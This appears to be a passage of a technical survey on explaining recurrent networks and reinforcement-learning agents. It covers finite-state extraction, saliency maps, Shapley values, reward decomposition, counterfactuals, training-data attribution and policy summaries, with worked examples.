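In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected early on that extraction can produce a finite machine whether or not the network works like one. Part of the argument concerns chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow. One example doubles a number at each step and keeps only the fractional part, while an observer writes A, B or C depending on which third of the range from 0 to 1 the number is in. Sequences that start from 0.300 and 0.301 produce the same letters for seven steps, but on the eighth the numbers are 0.800 and 0.056, which give C and A. Dividing the range more finely only delays the split. The extracted machine will appear to choose its next state at random, although the system follows an exact rule. Kolen shows that a network with three units can behave this way.

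The other part concerns the observer's choice of cells. For example, an observer might regularly note whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The notes consist of runs of "right" and "left" of nearly equal length. Across wheels of all speeds, these patterns form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, but a machine with a stack can. If the observer adds a middle region, the patterns form a language that even a machine with a stack can't recognise. The wheel is the same in both cases, so the difference in apparent complexity comes from the observer's choice of cells.

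The main reply, from *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996), is that if a network performs a finite-state computation, its state space must be organised like the smallest machine for that computation. The even-a's network is an example. If its state is 0.5 or higher, a b moves it to at least 0.76 and an a moves it to −0.76 or lower, and the same holds with the signs reversed. Even if noise shifts the state by up to 0.26 at every step, the network stays in the correct region for strings of any length. The two states are therefore a property of the network, and any sensible partition should find them.

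Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that networks with this kind of stability exist for any DFA. They programmed a 100-state machine into a network with 101 recurrent units. Once the weights were strong enough, the network made no errors on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols.

*On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1996) strengthens the reply by showing that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such systems to the power of finite automata. Casey had reached a similar conclusion for recurrent networks, but the proof contained an error, which *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* addresses.

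These results suggest how to look for states, but they do not show that a particular trained network is finite-state in a useful sense. Kolen defines two states as the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. L* applies a limited version of that test, because it separates states by how the network labels their continuations rather than by their position in the network's state space. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, likewise build their machines from a network's functional behaviour. In both approaches, the observer still chooses which outputs to compare.

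Kolen also concedes that none of this matters to someone who only wants the machine and will discard the network. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) uses extraction this way. It clusters a network's hidden states to build machines that turn one string into another, and splits a state when its transitions conflict.

Even a correct machine may be impossible to verify. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied recurrent language models with one layer of ReLU units. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a model assigns every string the same probability as a given finite-state machine does. This is because a single unit can store an entire stack of symbols in the digits of one number, and a network with two such stacks can carry out any computation. The question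 can be answered for a finite set of strings, but the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has. With finite precision, simple ReLU networks and GRUs are equivalent to finite automata, although LSTMs can also count. But one of the hardness results, on estimating the largest difference in probability over a finite set of strings, extends to LSTMs and to finite precision. A finite automaton can also be too large for a reader to understand, since a network with 100 units of 32 bits each can have up to 2^3200 states, or about 10^963.

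## Which observed features drive a policy

A finite-state machine shows how a policy moves between states, but each move depends on an observation, which may be a screen with thousands of pixels. Feature attribution scores the parts of the current observation by their effect on the agent. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a saliency map. For a short list of named features, such as position and speed, they often use Shapley values. Most of these methods hide or alter a feature and measure what changes, so the scores depend on how the feature is changed and what is measured. Earlier observations affect a recurrent policy through its hidden state, and to score them researchers need the attribution methods for recurrent networks described above.

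### How saliency maps for agents are made

Atrey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of saliency map for agents.

| Kind | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiate the network's outputs with respect to each pixel | Size of the derivative |
| Blur | Blur one patch of the frame and rerun the network | Change in the outputs |
| Object | Find each object by matching it to a template, paint over it and rerun the network | Change in the Q-values |
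| Attention | Build the agent with a layer that gives each part of the image a weight | The weight itself |

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced the blur method because gradient maps of Atari agents were hard to read. A gradient can point towards a change in the pixels that has no visual meaning, while covering part of the screen with a grey square adds edges that were not in the game. Blurring the ball mainly makes its position less certain. Their agents have an actor, which scores each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the situation. Each gets its own map:

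```
I'       = I ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(I) ⊙ M
S_actor  = ½ ‖ u(I) − u(I') ‖²
S_critic = ½ ( V(I) − V(I') )²
```

I is the current frame, and M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades outward. u is the actor's scores, which the network converts into action probabilities, and V is the critic's estimate. The team repeated the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 patches in a frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

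The actor's formula counts changes in all the action scores, even those that don't affect the policy. If blurring a patch raised each of four action scores by 1, the probabilities would stay the same, but the patch would score 2. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a related problem in DQN agents. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, which should change a faithful map a lot. The blur maps changed much less than maps made with black squares. Scoring only the chosen action made the blur maps depend far more on the output layer. SARFA, from *Explain Your Move* (2019), also focuses on the chosen action. It combines the drop in that action's probability with a measure of how much the other actions' probabilities change relative to one another.

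The blur also affects only the newest frame. In Pong, Greydanus's team found that their agent responded to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball, and concluded that it was exploiting the game's determinism by playing a fixed sequence of moves. That may be right, since Danesh and colleagues later found memorised sequences in another Pong policy. But this agent had an LSTM, which could carry over the ball's position and direction from earlier frames, so the map alone can't show whether the agent ignored the ball. To study memory, the team shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1 per cent and found that this had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They note that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

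Researchers can use attention maps without hiding any part of the input. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent that has to query its view of the game through a narrow attention layer. The agent played Atari games about as well as the leading agents of the time. The attention weights show directly which information the agent takes in, but the viewer still has to work out what the agent does with it.

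### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw the critic's saliency jump to the far left of the wall and stay there for 70 frames, and described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode". This observation does not by itself show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

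Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers test conclusions drawn from saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used the maps to support claims about agents, making 46 claims in all. The papers interpreted bright regions as the agent's focus in every claim and proposed an explanation of its behaviour in 40. They reported further experiments for only 3. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

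They propose writing each claim in a form that an experiment could contradict:

```
{concepts X} are salient  →  the agent has learned {representation R},
                             resulting in {behaviour B}
```

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly built tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The test changes the game so that the concept stays the same while its pixels move. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel in a different place should be about as salient as the original. For this test, the team used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

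Shifting the bricks sideways made the tunnel less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so further tests moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and others mirrored the whole scene. The original pattern did not follow the tunnel in any of these tests. In ordinary play, the tunnel always appears in its usual location, so a saliency map can't separate the effects of the two. Moving the bricks separated them and showed that the saliency depended heavily on location.

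The experiment rules out a general ability to spot tunnels that shows up equally wherever the tunnel is. It doesn't show whether the agent recognises tunnels only in familiar places, because the team measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. The team also trained its own agents, which had no memory, so the result casts more doubt on the inference than on the agent Greydanus's team studied.

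The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. The team reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, so the agent did respond to the score. Yet the score's saliency over time stayed close to normal in every case. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274. The saliency map identified a feature that affected the agent's play, but gave little indication of how much a given change to that feature would reduce the reward.

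Enemies also looked more salient when they were close to the player, which could mean that the agent had learned to watch for them. In the object maps, moving an enemy closer or farther away had almost no effect on its saliency, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.06 to 0.04. In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the team moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent sign. The team reports this as a lack of correlation. There seems to have been a weak correlation in ordinary play, but mostly because of something else that differs when enemies are near.

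### What saliency maps are good for

Atrey's team conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. Two of the three tested claims in their survey come from Annasamy and Sycara, whose work is a good example of exploration. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left although this no longer worked.

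Saliency maps can also help with debugging. Greydanus's team studied Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly and found that the maps showed no response to the ghosts, so they checked the reward and discovered that the agents received no penalty for being caught.

Greydanus's team also ran one test with a known answer. They added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert's most probable action, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same place. The team could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this is the only case in which Greydanus's team verified a map, and that the feature was one the team had inserted.

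Maier and colleagues want a harder test of attribution methods, with a known answer. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, and it exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games. The console's mechanism is complex but fully known, so researchers could check whether attribution methods recover it. So far, the team has shown only that gradients trace the path from the joystick to the screen. Even a method that recovered the console's mechanism might not work on the network playing the game.

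Researchers have also begun to measure saliency over many frames instead of interpreting single images. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance maps to follow how an agent's attention changes during training. It cites earlier work in which agents' saliency came to resemble human gaze as their play improved.

Even as a measure of which pixels matter, a map depends on how the researchers hide them. Huber and colleagues started with a fully covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is good, the network's output should recover quickly. The table shows how well maps made by covering squares predicted the chosen action's Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man. Higher scores are better.

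| Map | Frame obscured in black | Frame obscured with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Grey squares | About the same as random | 2.98 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The black-square map was excellent in one test and worse than a random ranking in the other. Blurring was meant to avoid this dependence, but it did well only with random colours. No method did best in every test, and the best method also depended on which output was being explained. In most of the games, SARFA did best with a black frame at finding what favoured the chosen action over the others, while covering squares did better at finding what made the situation valuable. For example, SARFA's maps never highlighted the displayed score, but the other methods' maps often did. The score is a good guide to how well a game is going but may have little to do with the next move.

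### Shapley values

Hiding the signs at the three junctions one at a time gave misleading totals. Shapley values avoid this problem, and their formula is:

```
φ_i = Σ_C  [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]
```

There are n features, and the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i. The characteristic function v(C) gives the result when only the features in C are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in C come before i.

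Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions. The values add up to the difference in outcome between knowing all the features and knowing none. Features that always add the same amount receive the same value. A feature that never adds anything receives zero. If a game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

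Suppose a vehicle observes whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether it is moving, and brakes only if both are true. The four possible states are equally likely. In the state where both are true, the probability of braking is 1. If the vehicle knew neither feature, its average behaviour would be to brake with probability 0.25. If it knew only one of them, the probability would be 0.5. The obstacle's value is therefore:

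```
φ_obstacle = ½ (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.375
```

The value for moving is also 0.375, and together they account for the full rise from 0.25 to 1.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey's 2025 framework gives behaviour, outcomes and predictions a characteristic function each, for a state s:

```
behaviour:   b(C) = E[ π(a|S)  |  S matches s on C ]
outcome:     o(C) = expected return from s if the agent acts on b(C)
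                    whenever it is in s, and follows π elsewhere
prediction:  p(C) = E[ V(S)  |  S matches s on C ]
```

The outcome function is the local one given earlier, and the averages again weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Among all policies that see only the features in C, the behaviour function has the smallest average squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities.

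In the braking example, suppose that failing to brake for an obstacle causes a crash with a reward of −10, that all other rewards are zero, and that the episode then ends. The three functions give different results when the vehicle is moving towards an obstacle.

| Features known | Probability of braking | Expected return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Obstacle only | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |
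| Moving only | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of each feature** | **0.375** | **3.75** | **0** |

The behaviour values explain why the vehicle brakes, and the outcome values show how much the information adds to its return. The prediction values are zero, even though a crash carries a large penalty, because the vehicle always brakes in time. Its expected return is therefore 0 in every state, and no feature helps to predict it.

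The last column shows why attributing the value function does not explain how well an agent performs. The value function makes predictions for an agent that sees everything when it acts, so hiding a feature changes the prediction but never the behaviour. Beechey and colleagues also found this in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, where an optimal agent always draws. Attributing the value function gave every square zero, including the two that showed the agent where it had to block.

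Shapley values computed on predicted return can also give weight to a feature that has no effect on performance. In one small grid, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and the best move is always north. The return is 8 from the two squares in the bottom row and 9 from the two above them. An agent that could not see its row would still go north and earn the same return. But the predicted return is 8.5 when the row is unknown, and learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers it to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. According to Beechey's team, several earlier studies applied SHAP, a popular package for estimating Shapley values, directly to value functions to explain agents.

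Behaviour values don't show how much each feature contributes to the return. In one square of another grid, the x coordinate contributed more than y to the probability of the best action, but both contributed equally to the return. Knowing x also made the worst action more likely. Some earlier studies averaged the actions themselves instead of their probabilities, which makes no sense when the actions are discrete. For example, if 0, 1 and 2 stand for left, straight on and right, the average of left and right is straight on.

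Saulières reports that researchers often describe a whole policy by calculating SHAP values for every state in one or more episodes. With the behaviour function above, a plain average of these values over the states would always be zero, because they measure departures from average behaviour. In the braking example, the obstacle feature's values for braking in the four states are 0.375, 0.125, −0.375 and −0.125. The values for predictions also average to zero, but those for outcomes can have a nonzero average.

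Exact values can also lead researchers to offer the kind of untested explanations that Atrey's team criticised. The 2025 paper on the framework reports that its predecessor accidentally swapped the x and y values in a taxi task. The earlier paper had given a plausible reason why y mattered more, based on only some of the combinations in the sum. The formula guarantees that credit adds up correctly, but an explanation of a particular value is still a hypothesis that needs testing.

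### The cost of exact values

An exact calculation requires the characteristic function for all 2^n feature sets, and each value is an average over the states. One of Beechey's examples, a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, is near the practical limit, with 16 features, 65,536 feature sets and about 175,000 states. Explaining outcomes also requires estimating the return of a different policy for each combination of state and feature set.

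*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, replaces these calculations with trained networks, in a method called FastSVERL.

1. The first network receives a state with some features replaced by a placeholder and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Different states can look identical once features are hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is the behaviour function.
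2. For outcomes, another network estimates the return if the agent acts on this average in the state of interest and follows its normal policy elsewhere.
3. A final network outputs the Shapley values of all the features at once. Training adjusts them so that, for randomly chosen sets C, the values of the features in C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅).
4. A correction divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so that the total is exact.

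The researchers measured accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the true values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome Shapley values. Errors were larger when one network was trained on another's estimates instead of exact values. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large compared with a value such as 0.375, so falling below this threshold does not guarantee a reliable ranking of features.

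The method was also run on versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates for the largest version as for the smallest. Nobody can calculate the true values at this size, and a low training error for the final network shows only that it agrees with the first network's estimates. But the results looked sensible in one example with 36 features, where the recent guesses that determined the code received most of the credit and the unused rows received none.

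A simpler variant removes the first network. At each training step, it picks one state that matches the visible features and uses the policy's action probability there. These samples are noisy but correct on average. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values.

The networks need frequent updates to keep up with a changing policy. Errors rose sharply when the agent improved quickly if the explanation was updated once or twice per policy update, but they stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates.

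### How to fill in a hidden feature

Beechey's averaging over matching states is the conditional approach. The marginal approach, which SHAP uses, keeps the visible features and draws the hidden ones from other states, as if the two were independent:

```
marginal:  v(C) = E[ π(a | features in C from s, the rest from S) ]
```

The vehicle that follows road signs, from the earlier discussion of outcomes, shows the difference. It meets two signs equally often. One points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the other points left and gives 2 miles. If the network uses only the arrow, then at the sign pointing right, the marginal approach gives the arrow a value of 0.5 for turning right and the distance a value of 0. The conditional approach gives each of them 0.25, because the distance alone identifies the sign and therefore the turn. The conditional approach would give the same values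 if the network used only the distance.

Supporters of the marginal approach argue that a feature the model never uses should receive zero. To get that answer, the method has to test the network on a sign that points right and gives 2 miles, which the vehicle never sees. Beechey and colleagues object that nobody can interpret a policy's response to an impossible state. They add that a feature with exactly no effect is rare, because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) also uses the conditional approach, to respect correlations between features. The choice of approach is likely to matter more as researchers apply Shapley values to policies with many inputs and actions, as *ReShap* (2026) does, because more of the inputs can be correlated.

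The better approach depends on what the researcher wants to know. Conditional values show which information is reflected in the agent's normal behaviour. They would be a poor guide for an engineer deciding whether the vehicle needs its distance reading, because the value of 0.25 suggests that the reading matters, but this network would drive exactly the same way without it.

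## Explaining actions by their consequences and by examples

Feature attribution can show that a vehicle braked because of an obstacle ahead, but not what would have happened if it had driven on. Researchers therefore estimate the consequences of each action. They also look for situations in which the agent would act differently, training experiences that led to a choice, and short examples of the agent's usual behavior. People can follow such explanations more easily than a heat map. But a plausible account of an action's consequences can contain wrong estimates, and even correct estimates may not have influenced the agent's choice.

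### Splitting the reward into parts

A Q-value is a single number, so it hides the trade-offs between one action and another. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful components and learn a separate Q for each component c:

```
R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a)
Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)
```

Suppose a spacecraft can fire its left or right engine as it lands, and its reward has separate components for fuel and landing.

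| Action | Fuel | Landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 | +8 | 6 |
| Right | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| Difference | −1 | +3 | 2 |

Left wins by 2 because its advantage in landing outweighs the extra fuel.

With many components, the list of differences becomes hard to read, so the team shortens it. Suppose one action is better than another by 5 for speed, 3 for distance and 1 for angle, but worse by 4 for fuel and 2 for crash risk. The disadvantages total 6, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is speed and distance, which total 8. The explanation lists these two advantages and omits angle. It also lists both fuel and crash risk, because together they outweigh speed alone and so make distance necessary.

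The component values are correct only with a suitable learning rule. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each component as if nothing else mattered. Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) instead evaluates every component for the action that the whole agent would take next. They move Q_c(s,a) towards different targets:

```
HRA:  r_c + γ max Q_c(s',a')
drQ:  r_c + γ Q_c(s',a⁺),  where a⁺ has the largest Σ_c Q_c(s',a')
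```

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ converges to the best policy and the correct component values when the values are stored in a table. They then tested neural versions in a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the correct values. The drQ version ended with almost no error, while HRA's errors stayed large. In the cell directly below a treasure worth 15, the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold and treasure components included the gold and treasure it could still collect later, but the agent never collected either.

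In a lunar-landing game with eight reward components, drQ agents learned to land safely. Near the landing pad, their choices depended almost entirely on terms for speed and distance, which designers had added to guide learning, even though the risk of crashing should have mattered most. The components also revealed a fault in the HRA agent, which predicted positive totals for some penalties. Researchers traced this to the training algorithm, which had turned small early errors into large ones.

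Reward decomposition needs a reward that can be written as a sum of parts, and Milani's team points out that the designer has to split it before the agent starts learning. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model splits the reward by rewriting the code of the reward function. A researcher can check that the parts still add up to the original reward, but it is harder to check that their names describe them accurately.

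How much the components explain also depends on the agent. If it picks the action with the highest total Q, the component values are part of the decision. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor-critic agents. In these agents, the components break down the critic's predictions, which shaped the actor during training but do not directly determine its actions.

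### When the consequences arrive

A Q-value also hides timing. A value of 5 could mean a small reward now or a large one much later. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict what will happen at each future step h:

```
O_h(s,a) = expected outcome h steps after taking action a in state s
Q(s,a)   = O_0(s,a) + γ O_1(s,a) + γ² O_2(s,a) + ...
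```

The outcome can be a reward or an event, such as picking up a passenger. For an event, O_h is the probability that it happens at step h. The method learns running totals and subtracts each from the next. If the expected number of pickups is 0.1 over the first four steps and 0.7 over the first five, the probability of a pickup at the fifth step is 0.6. The method can explain an existing policy, but it needs data in which the agent also tries actions that the policy would not take.

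The researchers tested it on a simulated taxi that must pick up and drop off a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of traffic. One unit of fuel made a large difference to the policy's predicted future.

| Starting fuel | Refuelling | Pickup | Drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Only if there is traffic early on | Steps 4–5 | Steps 9–11 |
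| 9 | Steps 4–12 | Steps 18–23 | Steps 23–29 |

With 10 units of fuel, the predictions also included a large penalty at step 10, when the taxi could run out of fuel after three traffic delays. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who doesn't want the taxi to take this risk could raise the penalty. An explanation that showed only the most likely future would omit the risk. Even over ten moves, the chance of meeting no traffic is only 35 per cent.

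The team compared the predictions with exact probabilities, found a mean squared error below 0.0006 for every event, and concluded that the explanations are reliable. However, the worst error for each type of event, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it rejected. A comparison between a chosen and a rejected action can therefore be badly wrong in particular states. The average error is probably so low partly because most events are very unlikely at most steps.

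### Causal chains

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph of causes and effects to show how one event leads to another, which predicted events alone do not show. In the paper's simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building supply depots allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. People draw the graph by hand, and regression models fitted to the agent's experience then estimate how strongly each action affects each variable.

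To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the graph from that action to the variables that bring reward. If the chain is long, it reports only the beginning and end. To explain why the agent did not build barracks instead, it uses the learned equations to simulate the conditions in which barracks would have been the better choice. In one example, these conditions included three supply depots, but the agent had only one. The method therefore explains that the agent needed more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

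Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict the agent's next action. They assumed that the agent takes the action with the largest predicted effect. With linear regression, accuracy was 94.7 per cent in StarCraft, which had four actions, and 83.8 per cent in CartPole, which had two. It fell to 56.9 per cent in a walking task with continuous actions, which the method does not handle well.

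These results show that the graph can be a good guide to behaviour, but they don't show that the policy uses it. The agent was model-free, and the statement about its goal comes from the human-drawn graph. If the agent had only memorised an order in which to build things, the method could have given the same explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes some of the human input by learning the graph from data, although people still have to specify the variables. A learned graph may describe the environment better, but the policy might still not use it.

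### What would have to be different

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. If a bank's system refuses a loan, for example, the applicant may want to know what to change so that the next application succeeds. Methods for classifiers usually look for an input that gives a different output but is as similar as possible to the original.

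Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this definition does not carry over to agents, which act in sequence and have goals and plans. They also warn that a counterfactual with unrealistic changes wastes people's time and reduces their trust. For an agent, a realistic alternative is usually one it could reach through its own actions and the rules of its environment. The taxi with 9 units of fuel would have gone straight to the passenger if it had had 10, and this alternative is realistic because the taxi can refuel at the station.

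The maze agent from earlier sections shows why similarity is not enough. Its hidden state at the junction is 0.41 after a cue of +1. Lowering the state to −0.01 would make a right turn slightly more likely, but neither cue leads to that state. The only alternative the agent can reach is −0.41, which follows a cue of −1.

The agent no longer sees the cue when it reaches the junction, so a counterfactual about the cue has to change an earlier observation. Other counterfactuals change the goal. If a taxi turns north because its passenger is going north, the useful alternative is a different destination, not a slightly different position. If the agent observes the destination, researchers can change it and rerun the policy, but if the destination is only in the reward function, they have to train another agent.

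Even a reachable counterfactual shows only where the agent's choice changes. Ruggeri's team says the taxi learned a fuel threshold between 9 and 10. But a policy from ordinary Q-learning can store separate values for every fuel level and position, without comparing the fuel with the distance. In that case the counterfactual would still be correct, but the taxi would not have chosen by judging that it had enough fuel.

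Researchers have developed few methods for explaining the actions of reinforcement-learning agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) combines several of them in one software package. According to the paper, researchers have so far applied counterfactuals only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Which training experiences led to a decision

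The change can also be in the agent's training data. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset. They look for recorded trajectories (sequences of observations, actions and rewards) without which the agent would have chosen differently. Testing every possible set of trajectories would take too long, so they test groups.

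1. A sequence model turns each trajectory into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors.
2. For each cluster, the researchers train a new agent on all the other data, with the same settings and starting weights.
3. They compare the new agents' actions with the original decision and keep the agents that differ most.
4. If several remain, they choose the one whose training data changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster missing from its data.

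The datasets contained 60 trajectories from a grid world, 717 from the Atari game Seaquest and 1,000 from a simulated running task. The team cut the Seaquest and running trajectories into pieces of 25 or 30 steps. Clustering produced 10, 8 and 10 groups, so the explanations required 28 extra training runs. Some groups matched recognisable behaviours, such as falling into lava or refilling an oxygen supply.

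The method can overlook experience that the dataset repeats. If the agent can learn to avoid lava from either of two clusters, removing only one may change nothing, just as hiding one copy of a repeated cue changed nothing for the maze agent. The procedure also selects a cluster even when none of the new agents changes its action, because all of them tie in step 3 and step 4 still picks one. Users therefore need to check that removing the selected cluster changed the action.

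In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) object that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. Their method finds shorter segments and attributes actions to them. *TREX* (2026) applies trajectory explanations to agents that must balance several objectives.

Most agents collect their own data, which makes attribution harder. An experience changes the policy, which then collects different experiences. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimates the effect of each record on a single round of policy updates. *RL-IF* (2026) follows the effect over several rounds and separates the direct change to the policy from the indirect change to the data it collects.

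Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, calculate the exact effect of removing experiences, but only for an agent that stores its Q-values in a table. They recorded every training update of a simulated self-driving car, then replayed the record with some updates changed. One replay left out all bad experiences, such as collisions and leaving the road. Another kept these experiences but removed the penalties for them. The results table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal.

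| Training stage | Full record | Without bad experiences | With bad experiences but no penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three other stages, the results differed by at most two drives. Removing only the penalties did more harm in the loop and pedestrian stages than removing the experiences altogether. The researchers explain that, with only the penalties removed, the agent could still learn from the other rewards that came with a dangerous action, such as the reward for moving forward.

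They also examined 47 decisions that one of the altered agents made shortly before failing, in states where the original agent would have acted differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the difference. In 46 cases, removing the group or its penalties made the original agent choose the failing agent's action. A single experience was enough to change the choice in 25 of the 47 cases.

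In one state, for example, the agent steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, it had gone straight ahead from that state and driven off the road.

| Change to episode 435's experience | Lead of "left and brake" over "straight ahead" |
|---|---|
| None | 6.14 |
| Penalty removed | 0.48 |
| Whole experience removed | −1.49 |

This is stronger evidence than a similar-looking trajectory would be, because the researchers changed the experience and measured the effect. But many choices in the full task were close, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so removing very little could sometimes reverse a choice. The original agent also passed through the state in question in only 38 of the 140 cases from which the team drew the 47 decisions. A replay does not show what the car would have done during training if the experience had never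 happened, because the rest of the record stays the same.

### Showing a few telling moments

An explanation of one decision gives little idea of how an agent behaves over thousands of steps. Policy summaries show selected clips instead. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects states where the choice of action appears to matter most:

```
importance(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)
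```

The maximum and minimum are over the available actions. A state with Q-values of 8, 7.9 and 7.8 has an importance of 0.2, while one with Q-values of 8, 7.9 and −90 has an importance of 98. *TREX* describes the method as finding important states during a run and adding the surrounding states and actions to make short clips. The method needs Q-values and recorded behaviour, but no extra training.

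The score measures how much the agent's estimates differ, which may not reflect how much is at stake. Irfan and colleagues provide an example, although they were not testing summaries. In a small grid with a cliff, a step off the edge had a Q-value of −109.17 with the full training record. When they removed the falls from the record, the Q-value stayed at its starting value of 0, and the agent walked off the cliff. A summary using the second set of values could easily leave out the cliff edge, where a viewer would most need to see the agent.

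The formula has other weaknesses even when the Q-values are correct. One disastrous action is enough for a state to count as important, even if the agent has several equally good alternatives and can easily avoid the disaster. A state in which every action leads to a crash scores close to zero, so a summary may omit the crash and show only the moments when the agent could still prevent it. The clips can also misrepresent ordinary behaviour, because the method chooses them for being unusual.

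Some methods measure importance without Q-values. Cheng and colleagues describe StateMask, which trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at as many steps as it can without greatly changing the final reward. The steps it cannot replace are the critical ones. StateMask tests importance directly by changing the agent's actions, but it requires many more runs in the environment. Methods that learn from recorded runs, such as AIRS, don't need these extra runs, but they depend on the quality of the recordings and may misjudge states that rarely appear in them.

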